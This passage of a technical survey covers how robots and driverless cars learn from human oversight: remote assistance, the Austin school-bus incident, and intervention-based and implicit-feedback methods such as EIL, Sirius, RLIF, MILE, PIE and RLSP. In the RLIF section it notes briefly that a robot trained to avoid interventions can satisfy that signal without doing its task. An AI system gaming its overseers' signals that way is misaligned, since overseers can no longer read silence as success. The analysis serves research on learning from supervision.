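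To tell which, one would need to know how many requests arrive and how long each takes. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Interiano (2026), responding for the driverless truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% now, but it gave no count. This suggests that its cars have become better at passing such obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

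Waymo's more detailed reply to the senator said that an exchange typically lasts only seconds, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. The agents' work may be harder than this suggests, because an agent who has started to study the scene has already made the effort, even if the car no longer needs the answer.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. It found that the average one-way delay between vehicle and agent ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies, with no federal standard for acceptable delay. Such delays matter a great deal when a person steers remotely. Most of these companies say their staff only give advice, in which case the seconds a person takes to understand the scene matter more. The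 exception is Tesla, whose staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

The companies' working hours suggest that they view fatigue differently. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. Tesla's staff typically actively work 7.5 hours of a shift, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Waymo lets tired agents log out and automatically passes their tasks to others. The companies describe these policies in letters that don't include error rates, so the letters can't be used to tell whether people make more mistakes late in a shift.

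A mistake by a remote agent can turn a safe decision into an unsafe one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe one such case. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

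The board has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent was working in Michigan, so the concern about overseas staff probably doesn't apply. A split-second delay also seems an unlikely cause, since the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove on. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it had two parts and "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were not active.

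Waymo says that its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this car followed it. A car that requests help because its confidence is low may have little basis for overruling the reply. This car had already stopped, correctly, and waiting would have been safer than requesting help. A needless request can therefore cause an error as well as waste a person's time.

By then, Waymo had already tried to correct how its cars behaved around school buses. It told regulators that it had finished a software fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The agency says most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA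 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate. The agency counted incidents regardless of cause, so the count doesn't show how often remote agents were at fault.

### Learning without further corrections

A fleet could also need less supervision if its robots learned from their own successes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested this with up to 96 two-armed robots. The researchers trained a VLA on demonstrations, then on corrections that people gave to several robots through human-gated DAgger. They then stopped collecting corrections. Instead, people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and the policy learned by imitating the successes.

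The system used failures to choose which successful attempts the policy trained on most. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end. It then searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, typically chose the ten closest, and trained the policy on them more often. For example, if robots kept fumbling the charger beside the box, the policy would train more on attempts that placed it correctly. In a test with 16 robots, success fell from 86.7% to 64.2% when the researchers removed this search and sampled the successful attempts evenly.

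The main results come from 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. In the phone-packaging task, the robot puts a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box and closes it, which takes two to three minutes. Learning from 96 robots raised the success rate on this task from 79.2% to 98.3%. A version of RECAP, which continued to use human corrections, reached 75.0% after one round of training.

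Corrections still produced the largest gain. Averaged over five tasks, success was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after corrections and 97.3% after the robots learned from their own attempts. The corrected policy also succeeded often enough to supply good examples for that last stage. By then, people may have had little left to teach it. Six operators who performed the packaging task by teleoperation succeeded 75.0% of the time, about as often as the policy did before it began learning from its own attempts.

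The method also needed a large fleet. With eight robots, the policy became worse than it started at phone packaging and stool assembly. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also produced more data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of fleet size and data volume. When the policy learned from human corrections instead, adding robots eventually stopped helping on phone charging and packaging, and reduced success on stool assembly. The researchers suggest this could be partly because people can monitor and correct only so many robots, and partly because the data changed.

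A person can label outcomes for a fleet of robots much more easily than correct their movements, because they can often judge the result by looking into the box at the end. But someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Each packaging robot produced a labelled attempt about every four minutes, so 96 robots would need about 24 labels and 24 resets a minute. Operators also monitored the robots for safety. The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, and the whole fleet stopped for an hour at noon while the operators had lunch.

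## What stepping in, and not stepping in, reveals

In the TIDE session, the operator watched for about 22 minutes and controlled the robot for less than one. Human-gated DAgger would learn only from the time the operator was in control. But throughout the session, the operator was deciding whether the robot needed help. Those decisions are implicit feedback, and they require no effort beyond the watching the operator already has to do.

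### Three inferences from one takeover

In the rally-car example from Spencer and colleagues, the expert took over when the car began to skid. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains in full how a robot can learn from the timing of such a takeover. Its method, EIL, assumes that the expert considers some range of behaviour good enough, doesn't intervene while the robot stays within that range, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The robot only has to drive well enough that the expert doesn't step in, even if the expert would drive differently.

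The robot gives every action a in every situation s a score, Q(s, a), and picks the action with the lowest score. Q plays the role of an estimate of future cost, though it doesn't have to add up actual costs. It only has to satisfy three constraints, where B is the limit of what is good enough:

- when the expert does not intervene, Q(s, robot's action) ≤ B
- just before an intervention, Q(s, robot's action) > B
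- during the intervention, Q(s, expert's action) < Q(s, any other action).

Whenever Q breaks a constraint, training applies a penalty equal to the size of the violation. Suppose a small car drives along a corridor for 40 steps. It stays near the middle for 25 steps and then drifts towards the right-hand wall. The expert takes over at step 41, steers left for ten steps and hands back control. Let B be 0, and count the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad. Before training, the scores at one step in each stretch might be:

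| Steps | What happens | Current score | What the score should be | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | The car drives near the middle | 0.3 | 0 or less | 0.3 |
| 26–40 | The car drifts towards the wall | −0.2 | Above 0 | 0.2 |
| 41–50 | The expert steers left | Left 0.4, straight 0.1, right 0.6 | Left lowest | 0.3 |

In the last row, steering left scores 0.3 more than going straight, and that difference gives the penalty. Steering left already scores less than steering right, so that comparison adds no penalty. Training changes Q to reduce the total penalty over all the recorded steps. Driving near the middle then scores lower, drifting towards the wall scores higher, and steering left becomes the best option beside the wall.

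Human-gated DAgger uses only the third constraint, so it can learn to recover from trouble without learning to avoid it. Spencer and colleagues describe a simple case where a robot chooses between two routes, and the expert always has to step in on one of them. The robot can copy the rescue perfectly and still take the same route next time, because nothing in its training data marks that choice as bad.

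The first two constraints don't use the expert's actions. EIL's mathematical guarantees therefore also hold when a person, such as the mug's owner with a remote control, can only press an emergency stop button.

### What one minute of expert driving taught

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car stopped colliding and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

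| Method | Steps under expert control | Total steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

The 311 steps amount to about one minute of expert control. Behaviour cloning still had collisions after 24 full demonstrations. Human-gated DAgger stopped colliding sooner than EIL, so EIL's extra inferences didn't save the expert any work in this test, but they made the driving smoother. The researchers explain that human-gated DAgger learned mostly from sudden recovery manoeuvres, while EIL also learned from the long stretches of steady driving when the expert didn't step in. In simulation, though, EIL needed the least expert control of all the methods.

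One minute was enough partly because the car had little to learn. It already had a map and a planner with 64 ready-made short paths, and its score combined four features and a constant, so training had to find only five numbers. The researchers had told the only expert to intervene as consistently as possible. At the same number of steps per minute, the 1,120 steps would be nearly four minutes of driving for the expert to watch.

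### Leaving out the moments before a takeover

Applying this idea to a robot arm with a large policy is harder, because there is no short list of features to score. Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, developed, keeps ordinary behaviour cloning and changes how much each recorded action counts. It sorts actions into demonstrations, interventions, the robot's own actions, and the 15 robot actions before each takeover. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. (EIL also used 15 steps, but because its planner looked 15 steps ahead.)

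The weight of each action depends on its group:

weight = share the group should have in training ÷ share it has in the data

Sirius weights the training data so that interventions count for 50% and the robot's actions before a takeover count for nothing. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. Suppose the data consist of 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 10% actions before takeovers and 60% other robot actions. The weights are then 1, 5, 0 and 0.5. The robot still imitates its other actions, but each counts a tenth as much as an action from an intervention. EIL teaches the robot to avoid what it did before a takeover, whereas Sirius only stops the robot from copying it.

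Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a column and hanging a tool, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds of deployment and retraining, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four. The next-best method also gives interventions extra weight but doesn't single out the actions before them. It was 8% behind in simulation and 27% behind on the real robot. The real-robot results are from one training run per method, with 32 trials each. In a separate simulated test, the success rate fell when Sirius treated the actions before a takeover like any other robot actions.

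The operator's share of control fell from round to round while the policy's success rate without help rose, so the robot was improving. The falling share alone would not have shown this, because an operator who was getting tired or more tolerant might also step in less.

Another test suggests that stepping in is more informative than not stepping in. To save storage, the researchers deleted some of the recorded runs. When they started with the runs that had the fewest interventions, the results were at least as good as with all the data, even when only about 15% of the nut-assembly data remained. No other rule, including deleting the runs with the most interventions, matched keeping everything. Runs with many interventions also contain a wider range of situations, which may explain part of the result.

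Each task had only one operator, so the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. The operator also had to monitor the robot constantly.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Both methods still copy what the expert does after taking over, but people can often see that something is wrong without being able to fix it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash is right to intervene, but a car that copied the braking would learn the wrong behaviour. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the decision to intervene as the only reward signal. The robot's action just before an intervention gets −1, and everything else gets 0. The robot then learns, through reinforcement learning, to act in ways that lead to as few interventions as possible.

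This also avoids choosing a fixed window of bad actions. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions, reduced by a discount factor at each step. With a factor of 0.99, an action that always leads to an intervention 15 steps later has a value of −0.99¹⁵, or about −0.86. If a different action at that point avoids the intervention, its value is 0 and the robot learns to prefer it. So the robot can find the step where things went wrong, provided it has tried both actions or can generalise from similar situations.

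Luo and colleagues used simulated experts to separate how well an expert acts from how well the expert judges. These experts acted badly, but they stepped in 95% of the time when a better-informed value function rated the robot's action clearly below the expert's. The table shows results with the weakest expert in each task, on a scale where a very good policy scores 100.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF, stepping in at bad actions | RLIF, stepping in at random | Human-gated DAgger |
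|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A robot can therefore become much better than its teacher if the teacher steps in at the right moments. Robots learned far less from random interventions, though the score of 75 on hopping shows that timing wasn't the only thing that helped. Performance also fell when the researchers made the experts' judgement less accurate. With a real person intervening, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate in six rounds, which took 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate in seven rounds.

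A robot can avoid interventions without doing its task. For example, a robot arm that holds a mug still might give its owner no reason to intervene, at least for a while. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows mathematically that interventions alone do not fully specify a task, and proposes training the robot to avoid them while staying close to its original policy. This worked better in the paper's experiments, which did not involve real people.

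### Modelling the decision to step in

Whether people step in depends on more than how well the robot is doing. They are more likely to stop an arm that is moving quickly towards a glass jar than one moving towards a plastic jar, and less likely to stop either if the controller is out of reach. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put these factors into a formula:

P(stepping in) = Φ(value of the person's own action − value expected from the robot − c)

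Here c is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability: 2% at −2, 50% at 0 and 98% at 2. The second value is what the person expects from the robot, because people usually have to decide before they see its next movement. Suppose the person's own action is better than the expected one by 3 for the glass jar and by 1 for the plastic jar:

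| | Controller in hand (c = 1) | Controller across the room (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Glass jar | 98% | 50% |
| Plastic jar | 50% | 2% |

If the person is holding the controller and lets the arm continue towards the glass jar, they almost certainly don't expect a collision. If the jar is plastic and the controller is across the room, they would probably do nothing even if they expected a collision, so the robot learns little from their inaction.

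The robot can't observe these values, but it can estimate them from its policy. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. If a person would steer left 80% of the time and go straight 10% of the time, steering left is worth about 2.1 more than going straight, since ln(80 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.1. MILE trains the policy together with a second network that predicts what the person expects the robot to do. Training compares predicted interventions with actual ones, and the policy's actions with the person's corrections. When the model predicts an intervention that doesn't happen, training adjusts one or both networks to lower the predicted chance of intervention in that situation.

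In simulation, MILE matched or beat every competing method, including Sirius and RLIF, with only a handful of intervention runs. But the simulated people stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. In a better test, on a real arm, MILE started from a policy that could not put an octagonal block through its hole and reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while competing imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, MILE also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network trained on the same kind of data.

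Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their formula is based only on the current situation, while a person may wait and let the robot fail in a recoverable way. The formula also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. Participants had watched three runs beforehand, which new users of a home robot would not have done.

### What the timing of corrections shows

Data from real interventions suggest that the first limitation is serious. *Q-OIL* (2026) compared the value of the robot's next action with that of the best possible action, and found almost the same ratio whether or not a person stepped in. People instead stepped in after recent progress, measured as the change in estimated value over the last few steps, had stalled or reversed. For example, when a robot scrapes a peg around beside its hole, each small movement may look reasonable, but after a few seconds a person can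 see that the robot is stuck. MILE's formula and RLIF's simulated experts both base interventions on a gap between actions at a single moment, so they may not represent real supervisors well.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the shape-sorting study, in which 120 people made 3,585 corrections. They trained a model on the history of each movement, using seven features such as the robot's direction and how directly it was approaching the goal. The model was better at predicting whether people would step in than one that used only the efficiency of the path, the usual measure in earlier work. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most predictions, which suggests that people pay more attention to how a robot is moving than to how far it has to go.

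The researchers then tested whether timing helps a robot work out which hole the person has in mind. If the arm first moves towards both the red and the blue holes, then turns towards the blue one, and the person grabs it just after the turn, red is a likely goal. Someone who wanted the green hole on the other side of the board would have had a reason to step in earlier. For corrections made before the last tenth of the movement, combining timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it gave better estimates than either source alone. Many corrections came later, and including them made the combined estimate worse than one without timing. Timing also added nothing once the person let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the correct hole.

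The robot's behaviour just before a correction can also show when it will need help. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compared a detector trained on situations during corrections with one trained on situations just before them. In ten runs without a person, the first detector never activated, while the second activated every time. A robot working alone rarely gets into the situations that a person creates while correcting it. Even the second detector caught only 17 of 36 new corrections on a marker-insertion task, which means that much of what prompts people to step in is still hard to predict.

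People's reaction times vary with the mistake. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons had eight people physically correct a robot arm that made planned errors while inserting a peg, pouring, and drawing on a whiteboard. They typically responded two to four seconds after an error began, and tended to respond sooner to safety errors than to task failures, so a fixed window before each takeover can't suit both. If Sirius ignores the last two seconds before a takeover but the person took four seconds to react, the robot will treat the first two seconds of mistakes as good behaviour.

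Pang and colleagues avoid this by treating all the motion before a push as an example of what not to do. Their robot represents a task as a map of where its arm should spend time. The path after the push gets a positive weight in this map, and the motion before it gets a negative one. When the robot learned to carry a cup upright from one demonstration and four corrections, adding the negative examples to the corrected paths reduced the error in the cup's angle by a further 20%. This makes sense for a cup that tilts from the beginning, but in a long task with one mistake near the end, it would also penalize many minutes of good work.

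### When silence does not mean approval

In the same study, participants spent about as long correcting error-free motions as faulty ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect mistakes. RLIF would penalise the robot for these corrections, and EIL would label the good motion that preceded them as bad.

The opposite error, saying nothing when something is wrong, is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the data. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 20% of situations, and the person never steps in needlessly. The table shows how often the robot is wrong when nobody steps in:

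| How the person supervises | Mistakes that prompt a correction | Mistakes among uncorrected situations |
|---|---|---|
| Always watching | 90% | 2% |
| Watching half the time | 45% | 12% |
| Not watching | 0% | 20% |

In the last row, the robot can learn nothing from silence. Wang and colleagues reported that people sometimes withheld necessary corrections even in the shape-sorting study, where participants expected a bonus for each success. Someone who has supervised a reliable robot for hours will probably miss more corrections as their vigilance falls.

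The methods differ in what they infer from silence and in how they allow for slow reactions:

| Method | When nobody steps in | Allowance for slow reactions |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | Marks the behaviour as good enough | Marks the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad |
| Sirius | Imitates the behaviour, usually at reduced weight | Ignores the last 15 actions before a takeover |
| RLIF | Gives no penalty | Passes the penalty back to earlier actions |
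| MILE | Considers the stakes and the effort of stepping in | None |
| Pang and colleagues' method | Learns nothing unless a push follows | Marks the motion before the push as bad |

None of them checks whether the person is watching. Spencer and colleagues showed in simulation that the robot fails to learn when the expert steps in too rarely, because it receives neither corrections nor demonstrations. In another test, their simulated expert judged similar-looking situations differently, and both EIL and human-gated DAgger stopped improving early. Partly because this family of learning methods needs consistent judgments, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) does not use it, though it divides up a drive the way EIL does.

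*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) represents attention more directly, through the expert's tolerance for error. The expert steps in when the robot's accumulated error exceeds that tolerance. If each step adds an error of 0.1, a focused expert with a tolerance of 0.25 steps in at the third step, while a distracted one with a tolerance of 0.95 steps in at the tenth. A single error of 1.5 would prompt both to step in immediately. A very distracted expert may never react. The model captures lateness well, but a high tolerance looks the same in the data whether the expert is distracted or doesn't mind the errors.

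People also stay silent because they have given up. If the mug's owner has pushed the arm down ten times and it keeps rising, they may decide another push isn't worth it. In MILE's formula, this would be a rise in c, but the designers fix c in advance. In RLIF, the interventions and penalties stop, just as they would if the robot had learned to carry the mug properly. Other people hold back to help, like the participants in Hilpert and colleagues' study who wanted to let the robot learn undisturbed.

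Independently checking whether the task succeeded would expose some of these cases, as it did for Sirius. It would not help with preferences, because delivering a mug safely by a path its owner dislikes still counts as a success. To account for preferences, the robot would at least need to detect whether anyone was watching before treating silence as approval.

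## Learning from what people do in a shared task

A robot can learn how someone likes a job done from what they do while working alongside it. They act constantly, whereas someone who only watches the robot may give it little to learn from for minutes at a time. If a cook always puts cheese on a pizza before the sauce, a robot that fetches ingredients could work out that it should bring the cheese first. The cook does nothing extra to teach it, since they would have added the cheese anyway.

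*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called PIE (preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback). A robot arm passes ingredients from a storage area to a shared workspace, where a person assembles a pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot doesn't know in what order the person wants them or how many containers the person will accept on the table at once. The person can press a "good" or "bad" button, but busy people rarely do. In the AIhub interview, Candon recalls that people playing a game with a robot gave it little feedback because they were concentrating on the game.

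### One set of weights for both partners

PIE gives each partner a reward with two parts:

reward = task reward + γ × (w · φ)

The task reward is highest for actions that move a needed topping towards the pizza. The second part is the preference reward. In it, φ lists features of an action, such as whether it puts cheese before sauce, and w gives the weight of each feature. The number γ sets how much preferences count relative to the task. The robot knows everything here except w.

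The person adds or returns ingredients, while the robot picks up and places containers. Because these actions differ, PIE describes them with separate feature lists, but it uses the same weights for both. A weight learned from the order in which the person adds toppings applies directly to the order in which the robot delivers them.

Each time the person acts, PIE stores that action as accepted and everything else the person could have done at that moment as rejected. If the person presses "good", PIE stores the robot's action as accepted and the robot's alternatives as rejected. A "bad" press does the reverse. Under the noisy-choice model, the probability of one piece of feedback is

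P(feedback) = sum of exp(β × reward) over the accepted actions ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the actions

The formula uses the person's reward when the feedback is one of the person's own actions and the robot's reward when it is a button press, and β can differ between the two. PIE multiplies the resulting probabilities over all the stored feedback and searches for the weights that maximize the product. It starts from many random guesses, improves each guess step by step, and averages the results. When new feedback arrives, the search resumes from the previous estimates.

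### One choice worked by hand

Suppose cheese and sauce are both within reach, the pizza base is bare, and the only feature is whether cheese goes on first. Adding cheese now has a feature value of 1 and adding sauce has a value of 0. The pizza needs both, so their task rewards are equal and cancel out. With β and γ both set to 1:

P(cheese first) = exp(w) ÷ (exp(w) + 1)

The robot starts with w = 0, which makes the two orders equally likely. The person then adds the cheese first. At w = 0, the logarithm of the probability of cheese first rises with w at a rate of 1 − P(cheese first), or 0.5. The robot increases w by this amount, to 0.5, which raises the predicted chance of cheese first to 62%. Delivering cheese first now scores 0.5 more than delivering sauce first, so the robot would bring the cheese first next time, although nobody has commented on its deliveries.

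If the robot had also delivered the sauce first and the person had pressed "bad", the press would contribute another 0.5. The same kind of step would take w to 1 and the prediction to 73%.

A "bad" press becomes much weaker when there are more options. Suppose the robot can deliver any of five ingredients, and only delivering cheese has a feature value of 1. Starting from w = 0, a "good" press for cheese contributes 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A "bad" press for sauce leaves four accepted actions, only one of which is delivering cheese, so it contributes 1/4 − 1/5 = 0.05. The person's own choices work like "good" presses because each one picks out a single action, which helps explain why they can be so informative.

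A single choice of cheese first cannot settle how large w should be, because the probability of that choice keeps rising as w grows. Mixed choices give a finite best fit. If the person puts cheese first on three pizzas and sauce first on one, the best fit is w = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, which makes cheese first 75% likely. A robot that assumed β = 10 would fit the same four choices with w ≈ 0.11, because the choices determine only β × w. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's rationality and their preferences from behaviour without further assumptions. The known task reward gives PIE some help, because a person who often adds toppings the pizza doesn't need is probably careless, whatever order they prefer.

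### Results in simulation

Candon and colleagues first ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each. The simulated people had random preferences over eight features, six about the order of ingredients and two about crowding on the workspace. The researchers measured error as the distance between the estimated and true weights, and averaged it over three levels of β (0.1, 1 and 10).

| What the robot learned from | Average error |
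|---|---|
| Button presses only | 0.25 |
| The person's actions only | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.15 |

The combination was significantly better than either signal alone. Part of its advantage over buttons alone comes from the lowest β. The simulated people always pressed the correct button, so a robot that assumed β = 0.1 for the presses discounted perfect feedback, and its error with buttons alone reached 0.44. Without that setting, the average error for buttons alone is roughly 0.15, still higher than the combination's average of less than 0.09.

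In a second experiment, the robot assumed β = 10 for people whose actions followed β = 1, or the reverse. Error was significantly higher than with the correct value, especially when people were less consistent than the robot assumed. A wrong β for the button presses raised the error less, from 0.10 to 0.12. The error was highest when both values were wrong.

The simulated people were ideal subjects for PIE because they chose their actions by PIE's own formula and pressed a button to give feedback at every step. Candon (2026) acknowledges in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* that constant feedback is unrealistic in a real collaboration and that researchers still lack a good model of when people choose to give it.

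### Results with real users

Twenty-one people, 16 of them students, then each made three pizzas with a real robot arm. Before these, each person made a practice pizza with a basic preference, which the researchers used to fit that person's values of β. Each participant picked a preference from a set, so the researchers knew the person's true preference. A small tabletop robot occasionally reminded participants to use the buttons. The researchers ran PIE on the recordings afterwards, so nobody worked with a robot that had learned their preferences.

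The table also shows the share of the robot's actions that would conflict with the person's preferences if it followed the learned weights. Standard errors are in brackets.

| What the robot learned from | Error in the weights | Conflicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Button presses only | 1.005 (0.070) | 46.6% (6.7) |
| The person's actions only | 0.911 (0.062) | 33.3% (6.7) |
| Both | 0.849 (0.055) | 36.4% (5.8) |

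The errors fall in the same order as in the simulations, but the advantage of combining sources is only a trend (overall test, F(2, 40) = 2.77, p = 0.07). Differences this large would turn up about 7% of the time if all three sources were equally good. Buttons alone produced significantly more error than the average of the three conditions (p = 0.037), but the researchers did not compare the conditions directly.

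On conflicting actions, which a user would be more likely to notice, learning from the person's actions alone did slightly better than combining them with button presses, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The study therefore gives some reason to learn from people's actions, but less reason to think that button presses add much. Even in the best condition, a third of the robot's actions would have gone against the person's wishes, possibly because three pizzas are too few to learn from.

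### When the person's work is a poor guide

PIE depends on the person wanting the same thing from both partners. This is plausible in the pizza task, because toppings should arrive in roughly the order they go on. But a cook who adds basil last may want it delivered first, to have time to wash and tear it. The shared weight would make the robot bring it last.

Fixed roles limit the robot's mistakes because it never has to decide which jobs to take on. At home it would have to decide, and what people do could mislead it. Someone who loves cooking and wants the robot only to wash up spends the evening cooking, which is the job the robot should leave alone. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes cross-training, in which the person and robot swap roles so that the robot can see how the person would do its job. Complex tasks need many rounds of this training,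 which can be tedious, so the work also sorts people into types that a robot can recognise when it meets someone new.

PIE also assumes that the robot knows which features matter. As with pushes, if a person makes a choice for any other reason, such as to keep the cheese away from a guest with an allergy, the robot would misread it as a preference about order or crowding.

PIE also assumes that people choose each action for its immediate reward. If someone added the sauce early only to clear space for the cheese, PIE would record a preference for sauce first. Candon and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when actions are large and rewards frequent, as in this task. If the reward came only at the end, PIE would need to estimate each action's future value.

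People also act on mistaken beliefs. A cook may start with the sauce only because the cheese is hidden behind a bowl. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models false beliefs and biases together with preferences, and finds that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. Button presses can be ambiguous too. Jeon and colleagues point to evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations. A "good" press may therefore mean that the robot did better than last time, whereas PIE takes it to mean that the action was better than the alternatives.

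A robot can also use a person's actions to judge what they need at the moment, without learning lasting preferences. *Learning to Assist* (2026) does this by training vision-language-action models (VLAs) on examples of collaboration and adjusting them as they run so that the robot doesn't help too early.

### Preferences left behind in a room

People's actions leave traces that a robot can use even if it never saw the actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

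Their method, RLSP (reward learning by simulating the past), considers what Alice might have done before the robot arrived. For any set of weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that would have left the room as it is now:

P(room now | w) = sum of P(past behaviour | w) over every past that ends in this room

It then looks for the weights that make the present room most likely, while also taking account of what it considered plausible beforehand.

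Suppose a careful person never breaks the vase and a careless one has a 20% chance of breaking it each day. A robot that starts out thinking the two are equally likely would be 56% sure that the person is careful if the vase has survived one day, 90% sure after ten days and 99.9% sure after 30. If the vase is in an attic that nobody visits, its survival is no evidence that the person is careful.

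The researchers tested RLSP in small grid worlds against robots that were penalised for changes to their surroundings. In one world, a toy train ran around a track. A robot penalised for any change immediately broke the train to stop it moving, while the RLSP robot left it alone. In another world, the train was running and one of two batteries was missing. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and didn't mind using batteries, so its robot delivered the remaining battery when the train needed it. The penalised robots did this only if their instructions mentioned the train.

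RLSP broke a vase that was nowhere near Alice's route. It avoided the same vase when the researchers did not give it her starting point, because it then had to account for routes on which she could have broken the vase.

The method also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. Overestimating that time strengthens the evidence about what to avoid, as with the vase, but weakens the evidence about what to do. Two apples in a basket suggest that Alice wants apples if she has just begun picking, but not if she has had all day.

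Shah and colleagues gave RLSP hand-written features and full knowledge of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the features with learned ones and trained a network to simulate backwards from the present. This recovered fairly good behaviour in simulated bodies from a small number of observed states, but the paper concludes that observed states cannot completely replace other ways of supervising the reward. The state of a room is usually evidence for leaving things as they are, so a household robot also has to weigh what it infers against its instructions, which are usually to change something.

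### Learning where things belong

Some recent work addresses the narrower question of where a particular person keeps things. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 online workers each arrange six sets of household objects in a setting such as a pantry or fridge. A model could use five of a person's arrangements, and any objects already placed in the sixth, to predict where the remaining objects should go.

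| Model | Evidence it used | Objects placed where the person put them |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Past arrangements and current scene | 59% |
| APRICOT, without asking questions | Past arrangements and current scene | 53% |
| TidyBot variant | One past arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current scene | 37% |

The models with both kinds of evidence did best, though the models also differed in other ways. The first three used GPT-4, now an old model, and ConSOR used no large language model. Some of ContextSortLM's lead over APRICOT comes from allowing several correct places for an object. People are flexible in this way. For example, one participant kept peanut butter on different shelves at different times.

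Exact matches may therefore understate how acceptable the results were. When 108 online raters judged a sample, 38% to 61% of them, depending on the type of furniture, thought ContextSortLM's arrangement perfectly matched the person's preferences. But the raters were strangers who had to infer those preferences from the same past arrangements, and some complained that the preferences were unclear.

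*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* starts from the idea that people have already arranged a room to suit themselves. But homes are often untidy, and a single coffee mug left in the fridge can mislead ContextSortLM. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) presents a system that is designed for rooms with objects already out of place and can also choose not to place an object. A small model learns one person's habits in one room and queries a language model only when it is uncertain.

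The system outperformed earlier language-model methods on Ramachandruni and Chernova's data and in a new set of rooms. A language model created these rooms by playing 30 imaginary residents, including some who keep everything low and within reach. The rooms are useful for testing how a system handles errors, but they don't show how real households behave.

A robot also needs a way to describe why an object belongs somewhere. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) scores arrangements on spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense grounds. General features like these could transfer between homes better than a list of features written for one kitchen, though they could still omit what matters most to a particular person.

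### When someone undoes the robot's work

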